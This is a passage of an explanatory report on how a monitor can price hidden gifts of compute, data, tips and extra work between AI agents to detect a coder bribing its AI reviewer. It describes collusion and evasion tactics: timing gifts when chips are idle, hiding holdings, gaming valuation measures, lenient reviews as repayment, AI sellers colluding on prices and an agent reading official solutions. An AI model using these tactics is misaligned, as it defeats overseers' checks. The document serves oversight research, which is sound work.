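A scheduler's log normally records when each job joined the queue, when it started and finished, and how many chips of which kind it needed. The monitor can use this to check, for each hour A gave away, whether A had a job that could have run on those chips. It then has to estimate what running that job on time was worth. Suppose the log for the three nights of A's gift looks like this:

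| Night | Hours given to B | A's waiting jobs | What the hours were worth to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | None | Nothing |
| Second | 12 | A training run that needs 64 chips at once | Nothing, because A did not have 64 idle chips |
| Third | 16 | An urgent test, which A then ran on 16 rented hours | $2.74 an hour, the rent A paid |

The 24 hours on the first two nights cost $2.40 in electricity. The 16 hours on the third night cost $43.84 in rent. They added no electricity cost, because the test would have used the same power on A's chips. The total is $46.24, more than ten times the cost of using idle chips.

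Often A rents nothing, and the job is late instead. The monitor then needs to know how late it was and what the delay cost. It can replay the log through a copy of the scheduler, with and without the gift, and compare when each job finishes. The replay is useful because one long job can hold up several others. If the test finished a day late and a day's delay cost $10, the gift cost $14 including electricity.

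The replay shows how long the delay was but not how much it cost. A company that charges its teams for compute, or lets them bid for it, has a record of what they were willing to pay. Otherwise, the monitor can look at past choices. A team that rented chips to avoid a two-day wait must have expected the wait to cost at least as much as the rent. If a team waited when chips were available to rent and it had the money, the delay probably cost it less than the rent would have. Priority labels are weaker evidence, since teams can usually mark a job as urgent for free.

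Queue logs can also make chips look less valuable than they are. When the wait is long, people and agents may not submit smaller jobs, so these never appear in the log. Agent A could also hold back its own jobs until after the gift so that its chips appear idle. A burst of submissions from A just after B's last night using the chips would be a reason to look further, though A might have just finished writing some code that day.

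Suppose agent C had a job waiting that could have used A's idle chips. When A lent them to B instead, the company lost the value of C's job, but A gave up nothing unless it would have gained by helping C. The monitor should therefore use A's own queue to estimate what A gave up, and the whole company's queue to estimate what the company lost. If C's job was clearly more valuable and A knew about it, A's decision to help its reviewer instead is worth investigating even though A gave up very little.

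### How circumstances change the value of the 40 hours

The cost of renting elsewhere, if B can, caps what the hours are worth to it. Suppose they improved B's research by $300 and would have cost $110 to rent. The figures then depend on the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Giver's cost | Receiver's value |
|---|---|---|
| The chips were idle and B could have rented elsewhere | $4 | $110 |
| A's urgent test had to move to rented chips | $46 | $110 |
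| The chips were idle, but A could take them back at any time | $4 | $82 |
| The chips were idle and B could not have rented elsewhere | $4 | $300 |

The $82 assumes that interruptions destroy a quarter of B's work, leaving 30 useful hours, and that B could have rented 30 guaranteed hours at $2.74 each instead. B would lose less work if it saved its progress often, and more if one interruption forced it to start again. A's cost stays low because A can reclaim the chips whenever it has a job for them. Interruptible hours can still be expensive. During the shortage in early 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, where Amazon can take the chips back.

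Suppose, as before, that B's script was worth $6 to A. When A's chips were idle, the compute it gave B cost only $4, so nothing about the exchange looks irregular. When A had to move its test, it gave up $46 for something worth $6, leaving $40 unexplained. A gift of compute is therefore much easier to challenge when it displaces the giver's own work, and an agent that wanted to bribe its reviewer would do better to wait until its chips were idle.

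A shortage helps such an agent because it can raise B's gain from $110 to $300 without increasing the cost of A's idle chips.

### Errors in pricing compute

Because the chips were idle, a monitor could easily conclude that B received nothing of value. If it records only the $4 the hours cost A, it will underestimate B's reason to be grateful for a gift worth at least $110.

Old prices can cause errors of a similar size. SemiAnalysis priced an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of almost 40%. Liquid Compute's B300 price rose from $4.55 to $7.72 in about a year, so a monitor using the older figure would value 40 hours at $182 instead of $309. Prices can also fall quickly. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, relays a SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX cut its rental price for small clusters of Nvidia's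 newer chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. A monitor should therefore store the price from the date of each transfer. If it applies one outdated price to every gift of compute, all its estimates will be wrong in the same direction, and examining more gifts will not correct them.

One agent can also give another compute without the log showing a transfer. A could run a model on its own chips to answer B's questions or generate training examples for B, then send B the text. The scheduler would record only that A used its own chips. To find such gifts, the monitor needs logs of model use that link each request to a task, so that it can tell when A's compute went towards B's work.

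The monitor can price this kind of gift by the token, the small unit of text that models read and write. Platts publishes prices per million tokens of output, and Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* combines many providers' prices into a daily figure. SemiAnalysis said in early 2026 that its own use of AI tools cost about $5 per million tokens on average. At that rate, 22 million tokens would be worth as much as A's 40 GPU-hours. But the rate depends heavily on the model, so an average could badly misprice text from an unusually cheap or expensive one. The token price also covers only the cost of producing the text, while the text's value to B depends on what B learns from it.

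## Valuing datasets and information

A could not use the chips it lent B until B had finished, but it still has the dataset and the tip after giving them away. A usually loses almost nothing by sharing such things, so the hard part of valuing them is working out how much they helped B.

### The cost of giving away a copy

Suppose agent A spent $500 on labels for its dataset because it needed them for its own work, and would have bought them even if it never shared the data with agent B. Giving B the dataset then costs A only the few cents it takes to copy and store the file.

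The exception is a gift that helps a rival. Yang and Kandasamy (2026), in *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities*, model competitors that swap copies of goods such as datasets and patents without using money. Their examples include university laboratories that race to publish and drug companies that share research data. An agent's welfare in the model is the number of goods it holds, minus a penalty for the goods that its rivals hold:

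welfare = own goods − Σ β × (each rival's goods)

β (beta) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly two agents compete. If A gives B a copy of something B lacks, B gains 1 and A loses β. If they swap one good each, each gains 1 − β. With a β of 0.2, A loses a fifth of what the good is worth to B when it gives a copy away, and each agent gains 0.8 from a swap.

Much of the harm from a swap falls on other agents. A third agent that competes equally strongly with A and B loses 0.4, because two of its rivals have each gained a good. These losses can outweigh the gains. Suppose six agents all compete at a β of 0.25 and pair off to swap. Each swap benefits the two agents that make it, but once all three swaps are done, each agent has gained 1 from its new good and lost 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 from its rivals' new goods, so all six are worse off.

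A and B work on different tasks for the same company, so their β should be near zero. It would be higher if the company ranked its agents against each other and gave the best ones more resources. A gift to a close rival would then need more explanation than the same gift to an agent on an unrelated project.

In the model, all goods are equally valuable and nobody passes on a copy it received, but AI agents may well pass copies on. If B can give the dataset to a third agent, A loses the chance to trade it to that agent, so A gives up more by making the original gift.

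Yang and Kandasamy also assume that the planner who arranges the swaps knows what each agent holds. They prove that if the planner had to ask agents what they hold, and kept proposing swaps until no useful ones remained, an agent could sometimes gain by lying. An agent with many goods could hide some, and the planner might then send it copies of things it already had, using up swaps that would have helped a rival. A monitor should therefore check what data agents hold from storage logs, not from the agents' own lists.

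### What a dataset is worth to its receiver

Suppose B has 5,000 small tasks to do, and each success is worth $1. Training on A's dataset raises B's success rate from 70% to 72%. The gain is

5,000 × (0.72 − 0.70) × $1 = $100

Buying the same labels would cost B $500, more than the $100 gain, so the receiver's value is the full $100. The fair range runs from almost nothing to $100. A monitor that valued the gift at what A spent on it would overestimate its value to B by a factor of five.

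The answer changes with the amount of work B has to do:

| B's tasks | Gain from the data | Replacement cost | Receiver's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20 | $500 | $20 |
| 5,000 | $100 | $500 | $100 |
| 25,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| 50,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |

Replacement cost can also be well below what A paid. If a language model could now produce equally good labels for $60, the dataset would be worth at most $60 to B, no matter how many tasks B had.

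A gain of two percentage points is hard to measure precisely. Suppose the monitor tests B with and without the data, using a different random sample of 1,000 tasks each time. The typical random error in the difference is about two points, so the monitor would value the dataset at $100, give or take $100. Using the same 1,000 tasks for both tests reduces the error, because some of the random variation cancels out. If the two versions of B get different results on a tenth of the tasks, the typical error falls to about one point, or $50.

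### Dividing credit among several datasets

The gain from A's dataset also depends on what other data B has. Suppose B can train on three datasets. X is A's gift, Y covers much of the same ground as X, and Z covers something else. B's success rates are:

| Datasets B trains on | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| X | 66% |
| Y | 66% |
| Z | 64% |
| X and Y | 68% |
| X and Z | 70% |
| Y and Z | 70% |
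| X, Y and Z | 72% |

The simplest way to value a dataset is to remove it and measure how far performance falls, which is called *leave-one-out*. Removing X alone lowers B's success rate by two points, removing Y alone lowers it by two, and removing Z alone lowers it by four. These drops add up to eight points, although the three datasets together raised the rate by 12. Leave-one-out undervalues X and Y because each partly makes up for the loss of the other. If they were identical, it would value both at zero, even if B badly needed one of them.

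In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou, in *What is your data worth?* (2019), proposed an alternative called *Data Shapley*. It adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The appraiser imagines adding the datasets one at a time, notes how much each one improves performance when it arrives, and averages the results over every possible order:

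| Order | X adds | Y adds | Z adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| X, Z, Y | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Y, X, Z | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Y, Z, X | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Z, X, Y | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Z, Y, X | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

The three values now add up to the full 12 points. The general formula for the value of dataset *i* is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here *n* is the number of datasets, *u* is performance, and the sum runs over every set *S* of the other datasets, including the empty set. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as *S*. X adds 6 with no other data, 4 on average with one other dataset, and 2 with both. The formula averages these three gains, which again gives 4.

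Ghorbani and Zou show that, apart from a choice of scale, this is the only formula that meets three conditions. Data that never changes performance must get a value of zero. Two pieces of data that always make the same difference must get the same value. And if overall performance is the sum of scores on several tests, the value of each piece of data must be the sum of its values on those tests.

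However, a fair share of the credit can differ from what a gift was worth. X's share is four points, or $200 over 5,000 tasks. If B already had Y and Z when A gave it X, the gift raised B's success rate by only two points, so the receiver's value was $100. A monitor that knows the date of the transfer should therefore compare how B performs using the data it held just before the transfer and just after it. Data Shapley is more useful when several gifts arrive together. If one agent gave B dataset X and another gave it Y on the same day, leave-one-out would value the gifts at $100 each, although together they were worth $400.

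### How much Data Shapley costs and how far to trust it

The formula needs a performance figure for every combination of datasets, and each figure normally means training another model. Three datasets have eight combinations, while 20 have more than a million. Ghorbani and Zou reduced the work by adding data in randomly sampled orders and stopping each run once further data made little difference. Their estimates were good enough to find faulty data, with deliberately mislabelled examples among the lowest valued. In a test with patient records from 22 British health centres, the Nottingham records had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, perhaps because age predicted the disease much less well there.

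Later methods need less computation. *Local Shapley* (2026) restricts the calculation to the training data relevant to each test question. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) trains one model for each data source and combines the models' scores to estimate how a model trained on any mixture would perform. With 20 sources, this takes only 20 rounds of training, though an exact Shapley calculation still takes over a million evaluations.

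*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) tracks each example's contribution while a single model trains. But the appraiser needs the test questions before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. A monitor that became suspicious after B had trained on A's data would have to train B's model again to use this method.

Language-model agents often use data without any training, by reading examples in their prompt. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that computing Shapley values takes relatively little compute in this case. It also mentions work on asking a language model to estimate how valuable data is. That would be the fastest method, but a monitor would need to check the estimates against measured gains before relying on them.

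The appraiser must still choose how to measure performance, and this choice can change the results dramatically. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) varied how the appraiser scores models trained on very few examples, where the usual training method may not work properly. This choice has no effect on the final model, but on a credit dataset it could change the median example's payout by about five times the average payout, and some payouts by as much as 15 times the average. They also show that an appraiser who wants to favour particular contributors can search through defensible measures for the one that helps them most, with little extra computation. An agent that appraised its own gifts could do the same to make them look small, so the monitor should choose the measure before it looks at any gift.

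Errors in the test questions can also distort the measured value of data. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (Shen, Yang and Liu, 2026) found that adding noise to the test set pushed the values of training examples towards zero. The study used a simplified form of Data Shapley, but if the pattern holds more widely, a monitor with a poor test would undervalue every gift of data.

Randomness in training alone can also make rankings of data highly inconsistent, according to earlier research cited in *f-INE* (2025). Sampling only some of the possible orders adds more noise, so *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) uses the same random orders for every performance measure. Any change in the rankings then comes from the measure itself.

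Even an accurate Data Shapley value can be a poor guide to which data an agent should get next. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, explain why choosing the highest-valued data sometimes works no better than choosing at random. In the example above, X, Y and Z all have a value of four points, but if B already has Y, Z would add four points and X only two. To correct for this, Tian and colleagues compute values separately for each test question and give less credit for questions that the chosen data already covers.

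Most of this research is about valuing individual examples, and a model may have thousands of them. A monitor valuing three or four whole datasets can test every combination and avoid sampling error, but it would still have to justify its choice of test.

### Valuing data by who chooses it

Companies often share data internally at no charge, and the monitor may have no convenient measure of performance. Blyumen and Farchi (2026), in *Data valuation model for non-monetary exchanges*, propose looking at which datasets people choose from an internal catalogue. Each user has one point to give, and the model divides it equally among the datasets that the user subscribes to. A dataset's score is the sum of the points it receives:

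score = Σ 1 / (number of datasets the subscriber uses)

Suppose one user subscribes only to dataset 1 and another subscribes to datasets 1 and 2. Dataset 1 scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and dataset 2 scores 0.5. These scores are also the Shapley values of a game in which a group of datasets is worth one point for each user who subscribes to at least one of them, so the Shapley values can be computed without evaluating every combination of datasets.

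The method can score a specialised dataset as highly as a popular one that has many more subscribers. In one of Blyumen and Farchi's examples, 70 people subscribe to the same seven popular datasets, so each dataset scores 70/7 = 10. Another dataset has only ten subscribers, but they use nothing else, so it also scores 10.

These scores depend on strong assumptions about choice. The model treats someone who picks two datasets as indifferent between them, and someone who picks only one as preferring it to the other. It also gives every user the same weight, however much time the data saves them. If a user needs two datasets together and neither is useful alone, each dataset gets half a point, the same as if the user had picked both out of curiosity. Blyumen and Farchi support the model with theory and invented examples, but do not compare its scores with measured benefits.

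The main limitation for a monitor is that the scores are not in dollars, so a monitor cannot tell from a score of 10 whether a dataset was worth more than the script B gave in return. Agents could also manipulate the scores if subscriptions are free. For example, B could reduce its contribution to the score of A's dataset from 1 to 0.1 by subscribing to nine other datasets that it never opens.

The catalogue can still provide evidence. If many agents with no influence over A's work choose A's dataset, B probably had a good reason to want it too. If A offers the dataset to everyone and only B, who reviews A's work, takes it, the monitor should find out whether B ever used it.

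### The value of a tip

Information is valuable when it leads someone to make a better decision. Its value is

expected payoff with the information − expected payoff without it

Suppose B has to choose between two approaches to a problem and earns $100 only if it chooses the right one. A tells B which to use, and A's tips of this kind are right 90% of the time, whichever approach is correct.

If B was already 60% sure of one approach, it could expect $60 without the tip and $90 by following it, so the tip is worth $30. If B was 95% sure, the same tip is worth nothing because it wouldn't change B's choice. If the tip agrees with B, B keeps its choice. If the tip contradicts B, B should ignore it, because there is a 9.5% chance that B is right and the tip is wrong (95% × 10%), but only a 4.5% chance that B is wrong and the tip is right (5% × 90%).

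For a choice between two approaches, the value is

$100 × max(0, accuracy of the tip − B's confidence)

where B's confidence is the probability it gives to the approach it favours, which is at least 50%.

| B's confidence before the tip | Value of a tip that is 90% accurate |
|---|---|
| 50% | $40 |
| 60% | $30 |
| 80% | $10 |
| 90% or more | $0 |

The tip's value depends on the stakes as well as on B's confidence. If the right choice paid $10,000 and B was 60% sure, the tip would be worth $3,000. The value also depends on B's alternatives. If B could have run an equally accurate test for $20, a tip otherwise worth $30 would be worth only $20.

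A monitor could estimate the tip's accuracy from A's past advice and look up the payoff in the company's plans. B's confidence is harder to establish, because an agent may never write it down. If the monitor can only place B's confidence between 60% and 85%, the tip could be worth anywhere from $5 to $30.

### Arrow's paradox and the timing of an appraisal

Information is hard to trade because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1962, "its value for the purchaser is not known until he knows the information" (quoted in *Raziel*, 2018). By then the buyer no longer needs to pay for it. If agent A shares a tip first, agent B can use it without giving anything back, but if A asks for something first, B can't tell whether the tip is any good.

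Hiding information until the buyer pays can ruin a market. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that buyers who cannot inspect the information will pay only an average price. Sellers with unusually good information then do better to leave, which lowers the average quality of what remains on sale.

Unlike a person, a software agent can have what it has seen erased, so it can inspect information without keeping it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated marketplace in which language-model agents inspect information, judge how useful it is, and forget it if they decide not to buy. Buyers got better results when they could inspect the information.

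An agent may also want to buy information to help it judge an offer, and then more information to help it judge that information. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) sets out rules for a chain of such purchases. At each step, the agent may base its decision on information it bought, but not on offers it inspected and turned down.

Without such a marketplace, one side has to trust the other, so honest agents will often share a tip now and receive something for it weeks later. A bribe can follow the same pattern, so a delay between A's tip and what B gives back is only weak evidence of a hidden payment.

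The paradox also affects a monitor that tries to value the tip afterwards, because the tip changes B's confidence, and the monitor needs the confidence B had before it. Suppose B was 60% sure of an approach and A's tip agreed with it. B should now be about 93% sure. If B honestly reported 93% and the monitor put that into the formula, the tip would appear worthless. If the tip had contradicted B, B should now be about 86% sure of the other approach, and the formula would give about $4. The true value was $30 in both cases.

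The best remedy is to record B's preferred approach and its confidence before it reads the tip. If nobody did so, the monitor may be able to restore a copy of B saved before the message arrived and ask it for both. The copy should have only the notes and data that B had at the time. Another way to get an early valuation is to ask agents to bid for information before they see it (discussed in a later section). Judging the tip by its eventual results brings back the problem of luck.

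### What past prices are worth to colluding sellers

The information discussed so far was valuable because it helped B do its assigned work. Information can also be valuable because it helps agents collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much two AI sellers' prices depended on what each seller could see.

The two sellers were copies of an open-weight language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In each round, both set a price for the same product, which cost them $1 a unit. The experimenters told them to maximise long-run profit but did not explain how demand worked or suggest that they cooperate. A run ended when the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Ordinary competition would have produced a price of about $1.47, while a monopolist would have charged about $1.92.

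When both sellers could see each other's past prices, the average price was $1.80. When one of them could see only its own records, the average fell to about $1.58, a drop of 12.5%. In a representative run, the seller with less information kept its price at $1.60, and the other learned to undercut it at $1.55.

Keppo and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, because a full run could take two or three days. The results were consistent across runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But ten runs with one model and one set of demand figures cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. The experiment also didn't test what happens when neither seller can see the other's prices, so it can't separate the effect of having less information from the effect of unequal information.

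The price drop is only an indirect measure of what the information was worth to the sellers. Their profits can be calculated from the paper's demand formula. With 1,000 potential customers in each round, the profits at the prices from the representative run would be roughly:

| Seller | One seller cannot see the other's prices | Both see all prices |
|---|---|---|
| Seller with full information | $277 | $327 |
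| Seller with less information | $248 | $327 |

If the better-informed seller shared its past prices and both sellers then charged $1.80, its rival would gain about $79 a round. The seller that shared would gain about $49, so its cost of sharing would be negative. Customers would pay for both gains. Yang and Kandasamy's model predicts a positive cost, because it assumes that helping a rival always hurts the giver.

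A check with another model, GPT-5-mini, shows why profit is a better measure than price. In five runs per condition, unequal information again lowered the average price, from $2.31 to $2.09. Both prices are above the monopoly price, so the sellers would have earned more by charging less. By the same demand formula, each would earn about $239 a round at the higher price and $318 at the lower one. Equal access to information therefore had negative value for the sellers, even though it raised the price.

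Keppo and colleagues' theory explains why seeing past prices should help sellers collude. A seller that secretly undercuts its partner makes a quick profit, and loses future profits only if the partner notices. The seller will keep to the high price if the weight it places on the next round's profit, compared with this round's, is at least

D / (D + ρL)

where *D* is the extra profit from undercutting once, *L* is the profit lost in each later round if cooperation ends, and ρ (rho) is the chance that the partner notices. Suppose *D* is 2 and *L* is 3. If the partner always notices, a weight of 0.4 is enough. If it notices half the time, the weight has to be at least 0.57. If it never notices, no seller that values future profits less than present ones will cooperate.

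The same reasoning applies if A and B have a corrupt bargain. Suppose B sends A its private review notes, which show that B saw a fault in A's code and kept quiet. The notes may not help A write better code, so a monitor that valued them by A's performance would put their value near zero. But they let A check that B is keeping the bargain, which could be worth a great deal to both of them.

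## Valuing careful work on another agent's task

Extra care on one of B's subtasks is the hardest of A's gifts to value, because it is part of work that the company told A to do and can't be appraised separately. The monitor has to estimate how well A would have done the same job for someone else.

A can also threaten to withdraw its care. If B rejects A's code, A can go back to doing ordinary or slightly poor work on B's subtask, and nobody could easily prove that it did so on purpose. If the threat works, A never has to carry it out, and anyone reading the logs sees only that A does consistently good work for B.

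### When a principal wants agents to help each other

Employers often want workers to help each other, so extra care on another agent's task is not suspicious in itself. Itoh (1991), in *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations*, modelled workers who each choose how much effort to put into their own task and how much into a colleague's. He found that the employer wants workers either to stick to their own tasks or to help each other a lot.

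The employer cannot see effort, so it has to pay for results. To get worker A to help worker B, it has to tie A's pay to B's results, which partly depend on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. If helping B also takes effort away from A's own task, the employer has to pay a fixed amount of this compensation to get even a little help, so it should buy a lot of help or none.

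*Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (1991), a working paper by Itoh, covers the case where helping B does not make A's own task harder. A little help is then almost no burden to A. B responds by working less, but the employer saves more on B's incentives than it loses from B's reduced effort, because the last bit of effort from a single worker is expensive to motivate. Both workers should then share responsibility for both tasks. This case does not fit an AI agent that is short of turns, like GPT-6-Luna in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues.

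These models suggest that a monitor should check whether the principal gave A any reason to care about B's results. If the company scores A on a joint project with B, it should expect A to take extra care. If it scores A only on A's own code, extra care on B's task needs another explanation, which may be innocent. Itoh notes that workers may enjoy helping up to a point without any reward.

Workers can also make agreements with each other that the employer did not arrange. Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating trade among agents*, studied when such agreements benefit the employer. By Itoh's account, the employer benefits only if the workers can see each other's effort and their results do not depend too much on the same luck. If the workers see only what the employer sees, they can insure each other against bad luck but cannot hold each other to working hard, and the employer never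 gains.

Suppose an employer pays each of two workers 40% of the value of its own output, then switches to paying each 20% of the value of both outputs. Workers acting separately would work less, because each now keeps only 20% of what its effort adds. Workers who can see each other's effort can agree to work as hard as before, since together they still keep 40% of each output. If luck affects the two tasks independently, the variance of each worker's pay halves, so the employer can pay them less for bearing risk and get the same work.

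When the same luck affects both tasks, the employer may do better by comparing the workers, because comparison cancels out the shared luck. For two equally cautious workers with equally uncertain tasks, Itoh's formulas imply that agreements are better for the employer when the correlation between the workers' results is below 0.5, and comparison is better when it is above 0.5.

This applies only partly to AI agents. Agents can sometimes read each other's logs, which would let them see each other's effort. But copies of one model may fail on the same problems, and the employer's saving depends on an aversion to risk that language models may not have. The theory also concerns agreements to work hard, whereas B might repay A's careful work with a lenient review. That review is not productive, even if A's work is, and Tirole's model shows why a principal would want to prevent that part of the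 deal.

### How trust can support both good work and kickbacks

A *relational contract* is an informal agreement that both sides keep because they value their future dealings. For example, a buyer who cannot prove in court that goods were poor can still stop ordering them. In *Managing Relational Contracts*, Troya-Martinez and Wren-Lewis (2023) analysed what happens when a manager runs such a relationship on a principal's behalf and can take kickbacks from the supplier.

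Their earlier draft, *Relational incentive contracts with collusion* (2017), sets out the model in detail. The principal gives the manager a share of the profit and caps the bonus she may pay. The supplier chooses how much hidden effort to put in, and more effort makes success more likely. The manager then decides whether to pay the bonus, and the supplier decides whether to pay her a kickback, though no court will enforce either payment.

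Suppose the manager receives 10% of the profit, a success is worth $500, and the maximum bonus is $100. The bonus costs the manager $10 and gives the supplier $100, so it leaves the two of them $90 better off at the principal's expense. What they do next depends on how much they value the relationship:

- If they value it only a little, the manager cannot count on a kickback in return for an undeserved bonus, so she pays only for success. A success then brings the pair $140, made up of her $50 share and the $90 gain from the bonus.
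- If they value it highly, she can pay the bonus every time and trust the supplier to return part of it. A success now brings the pair only an extra $50, so they have less reason to work for it.

Greater trust can therefore reduce effort, but kickbacks can increase effort when trust is scarce. A manager may be tempted to withhold a bonus that the supplier has earned, but the supplier can then withhold her kickback. This makes her promise of a bonus more believable, so the supplier may work harder than it would for the principal directly. As evidence, the draft cites a study by Cole and Tran of a supplier whose client held back about 20% of the price until it was satisfied with the quality. The supplier paid the kickback only after receiving the full price.

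FREE Policy Briefs' *Managing Relational Contracts* (2018) describes a case in which good service and kickbacks were hard to separate. The clothing retailer Aéropostale accused its chief merchandising manager, Christopher Finazzo, of taking more than $25 million in kickbacks from a supplier, South Bay, in return for inflated prices. Finazzo said he favoured South Bay because its quality was higher and it adapted to Aéropostale's needs. A jury convicted him and the supplier of fraud in 2013. In 2017 an appeals court ordered a new calculation of what they owed, because the size of the kickbacks did not establish how much Aéropostale had lost, if anything.

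In the running example, B's approval corresponds to the bonus and A's care to the kickback. B bears little of the harm from faulty code, so it loses little by approving it. But the relationship may also help A and B work well together, so breaking it up, for instance by swapping partners, could end the good work as well as the bribery.

### Five measures of effort

A monitor can measure A's effort by its tokens, tool calls, running time, checks on its own work, or the quality of the result, but these measures can disagree. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared models at their default and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks. On tasks containing a problem that nobody was responsible for, one model wrote 26% more tokens at high effort but made 54 tool calls instead of 89. It concentrated on its assigned work and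 read less of the shared workspace, where it might have found the problem.

*Tokens* measure what A spends, but spending more may achieve nothing. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at different effort settings on the same tasks. On coding tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. They call reasoning effort a *credence good*, meaning a buyer cannot tell how much of it was necessary even after seeing the result.

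B has the same difficulty. If it cannot tell that A took extra care, it has no reason to return the favour. A may therefore have to tell B about it, and the monitor might find that message.

*Tool calls* can rise because an agent reasons less. On tasks it could solve at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning turned off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off. *Running time* is even less reliable, because a busy server or a slow test can lengthen it without any extra work from A.

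Checks are imperfect evidence of care because an agent can check the wrong thing. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 increased its verification steps from 6.6 to 12.3 on terminal tasks it passed at both settings, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. In another case, GLM-5.2 made more checks at its highest effort setting but deleted part of a repository's history that the task required it to keep, while its lower-effort run passed.

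The *quality of the result* is closest to what B cares about, but an agent can get a good result by taking a shortcut. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the official solution in the repository's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

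Luck also affects quality. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort on 89 terminal tasks, it solved five tasks it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously solved. Each task ran only once per setting, and further tests suggested that such reversals occur about as often as chance would predict. One good result is therefore weak evidence of A's care. The monitor can estimate the cost of that care to A from token use, but it needs success rates over many tasks to estimate the value to B.

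### Building a baseline from work for other partners

The monitor should compare A's work for B with A's work for other partners, because agents have different habits. Agents also differ in how strictly they review. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents reviewed the same 117 papers. Codex gave the lowest scores and Kimi Code the highest, whichever agent had written the paper, and their averages differed by 2.8 points. If B approves more of A's code than other reviewers do, B may just be lenient, so the monitor should check how B treats code of similar quality from other agents.

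The tasks also have to be equally difficult. Suppose A's record for its other partners looks like this:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A's average tokens per task | 15,000 | 27,500 |
| A's success rate | 90% | 65% |
| Share of other partners' tasks | 80% | 20% |
| Share of B's tasks | 60% | 40% |

A succeeds on 85% of its other partners' tasks. But B gives it more hard ones, so the right baseline for B is

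0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 65% = 80%

The same calculation gives a baseline of 20,000 tokens. If A succeeds on 92% of B's tasks, the unexplained difference is 12 points, although the difference in the raw records is only seven.

The monitor should grade a task's difficulty before A starts, or estimate it from other agents' success rates on similar tasks. If it judged difficulty by how many tokens A used, A's extra care would make B's tasks look harder, and adjusting for difficulty would hide the gift.

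A difference that remains after careful adjustment can still have an innocent cause. B may write clearer instructions, A may know B's project well, or the company may have told A to give B's work priority. The baseline can also be misleading if A neglects everyone except B. If A's model and instructions have not changed, looking at A's work from before B became its reviewer would help the monitor tell neglect of the others from extra care for B.

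### Cheap care with a large benefit

Suppose A usually spends 20,000 tokens on tasks like B's and succeeds 80% of the time, but for B it spends 60,000 and succeeds 92% of the time. At $10 per million tokens, the extra care costs

40,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.40

If a success is worth $200 to B, the care gives B

(0.92 − 0.80) × $200 = $24

B gains 60 times what A spends. Over 100 tasks, A would spend $40 and B would gain $2,400.

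Both figures depend on what else A and B could have done. If A has a fixed allowance of tokens, the extra 40,000 could have covered two more ordinary tasks. If those were also worth $200 each to A, it gave up 2 × 0.8 × $200 = $320. So careful work, a very efficient gift when tokens are plentiful, can be wasteful when they are scarce. If B could have had an equally careful agent do the task for 60,000 tokens, A's care saved B only $0.60. The $24 figure applies when B has to rely on A, for example because the company assigned the subtask to A.

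The monitor also cannot value care at a fixed rate per token. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models accuracy as

accuracy = M(1 − e^(−kx))

where *x* is the number of tokens, *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and *k* determines how quickly it approaches that limit. A curve through A's two results levels off at about 92.2%. On that curve, A would already succeed 90.6% of the time with 40,000 tokens. The first 20,000 extra tokens are therefore worth about $21 to B, and the next 20,000 about $3. Another 40,000 would be worth about 40 cents, roughly what they cost. Real models can depart from such a smooth curve, so the monitor should use measured success rates where it has them.

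### How many tasks the monitor needs

A could succeed on 92 of 100 tasks for B and 80 of 100 for others partly by luck. To compare success rates p₁ and p₂, the monitor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks for B and the same number for other partners. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the monitor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 80% and 92%, the formula gives

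7.84 × (0.16 + 0.0736) / 0.0144 ≈ 127

B would have gained about $3,000 by then. If a long record already establishes the baseline at 80%, about 70 of B's tasks are enough.

Smaller gifts take far longer to detect. If A's care raised its success rate only from 80% to 84%, the monitor would need about 1,440 tasks on each side. The care would be worth $8 a task, so B could gain over $11,000 before the monitor had enough evidence.

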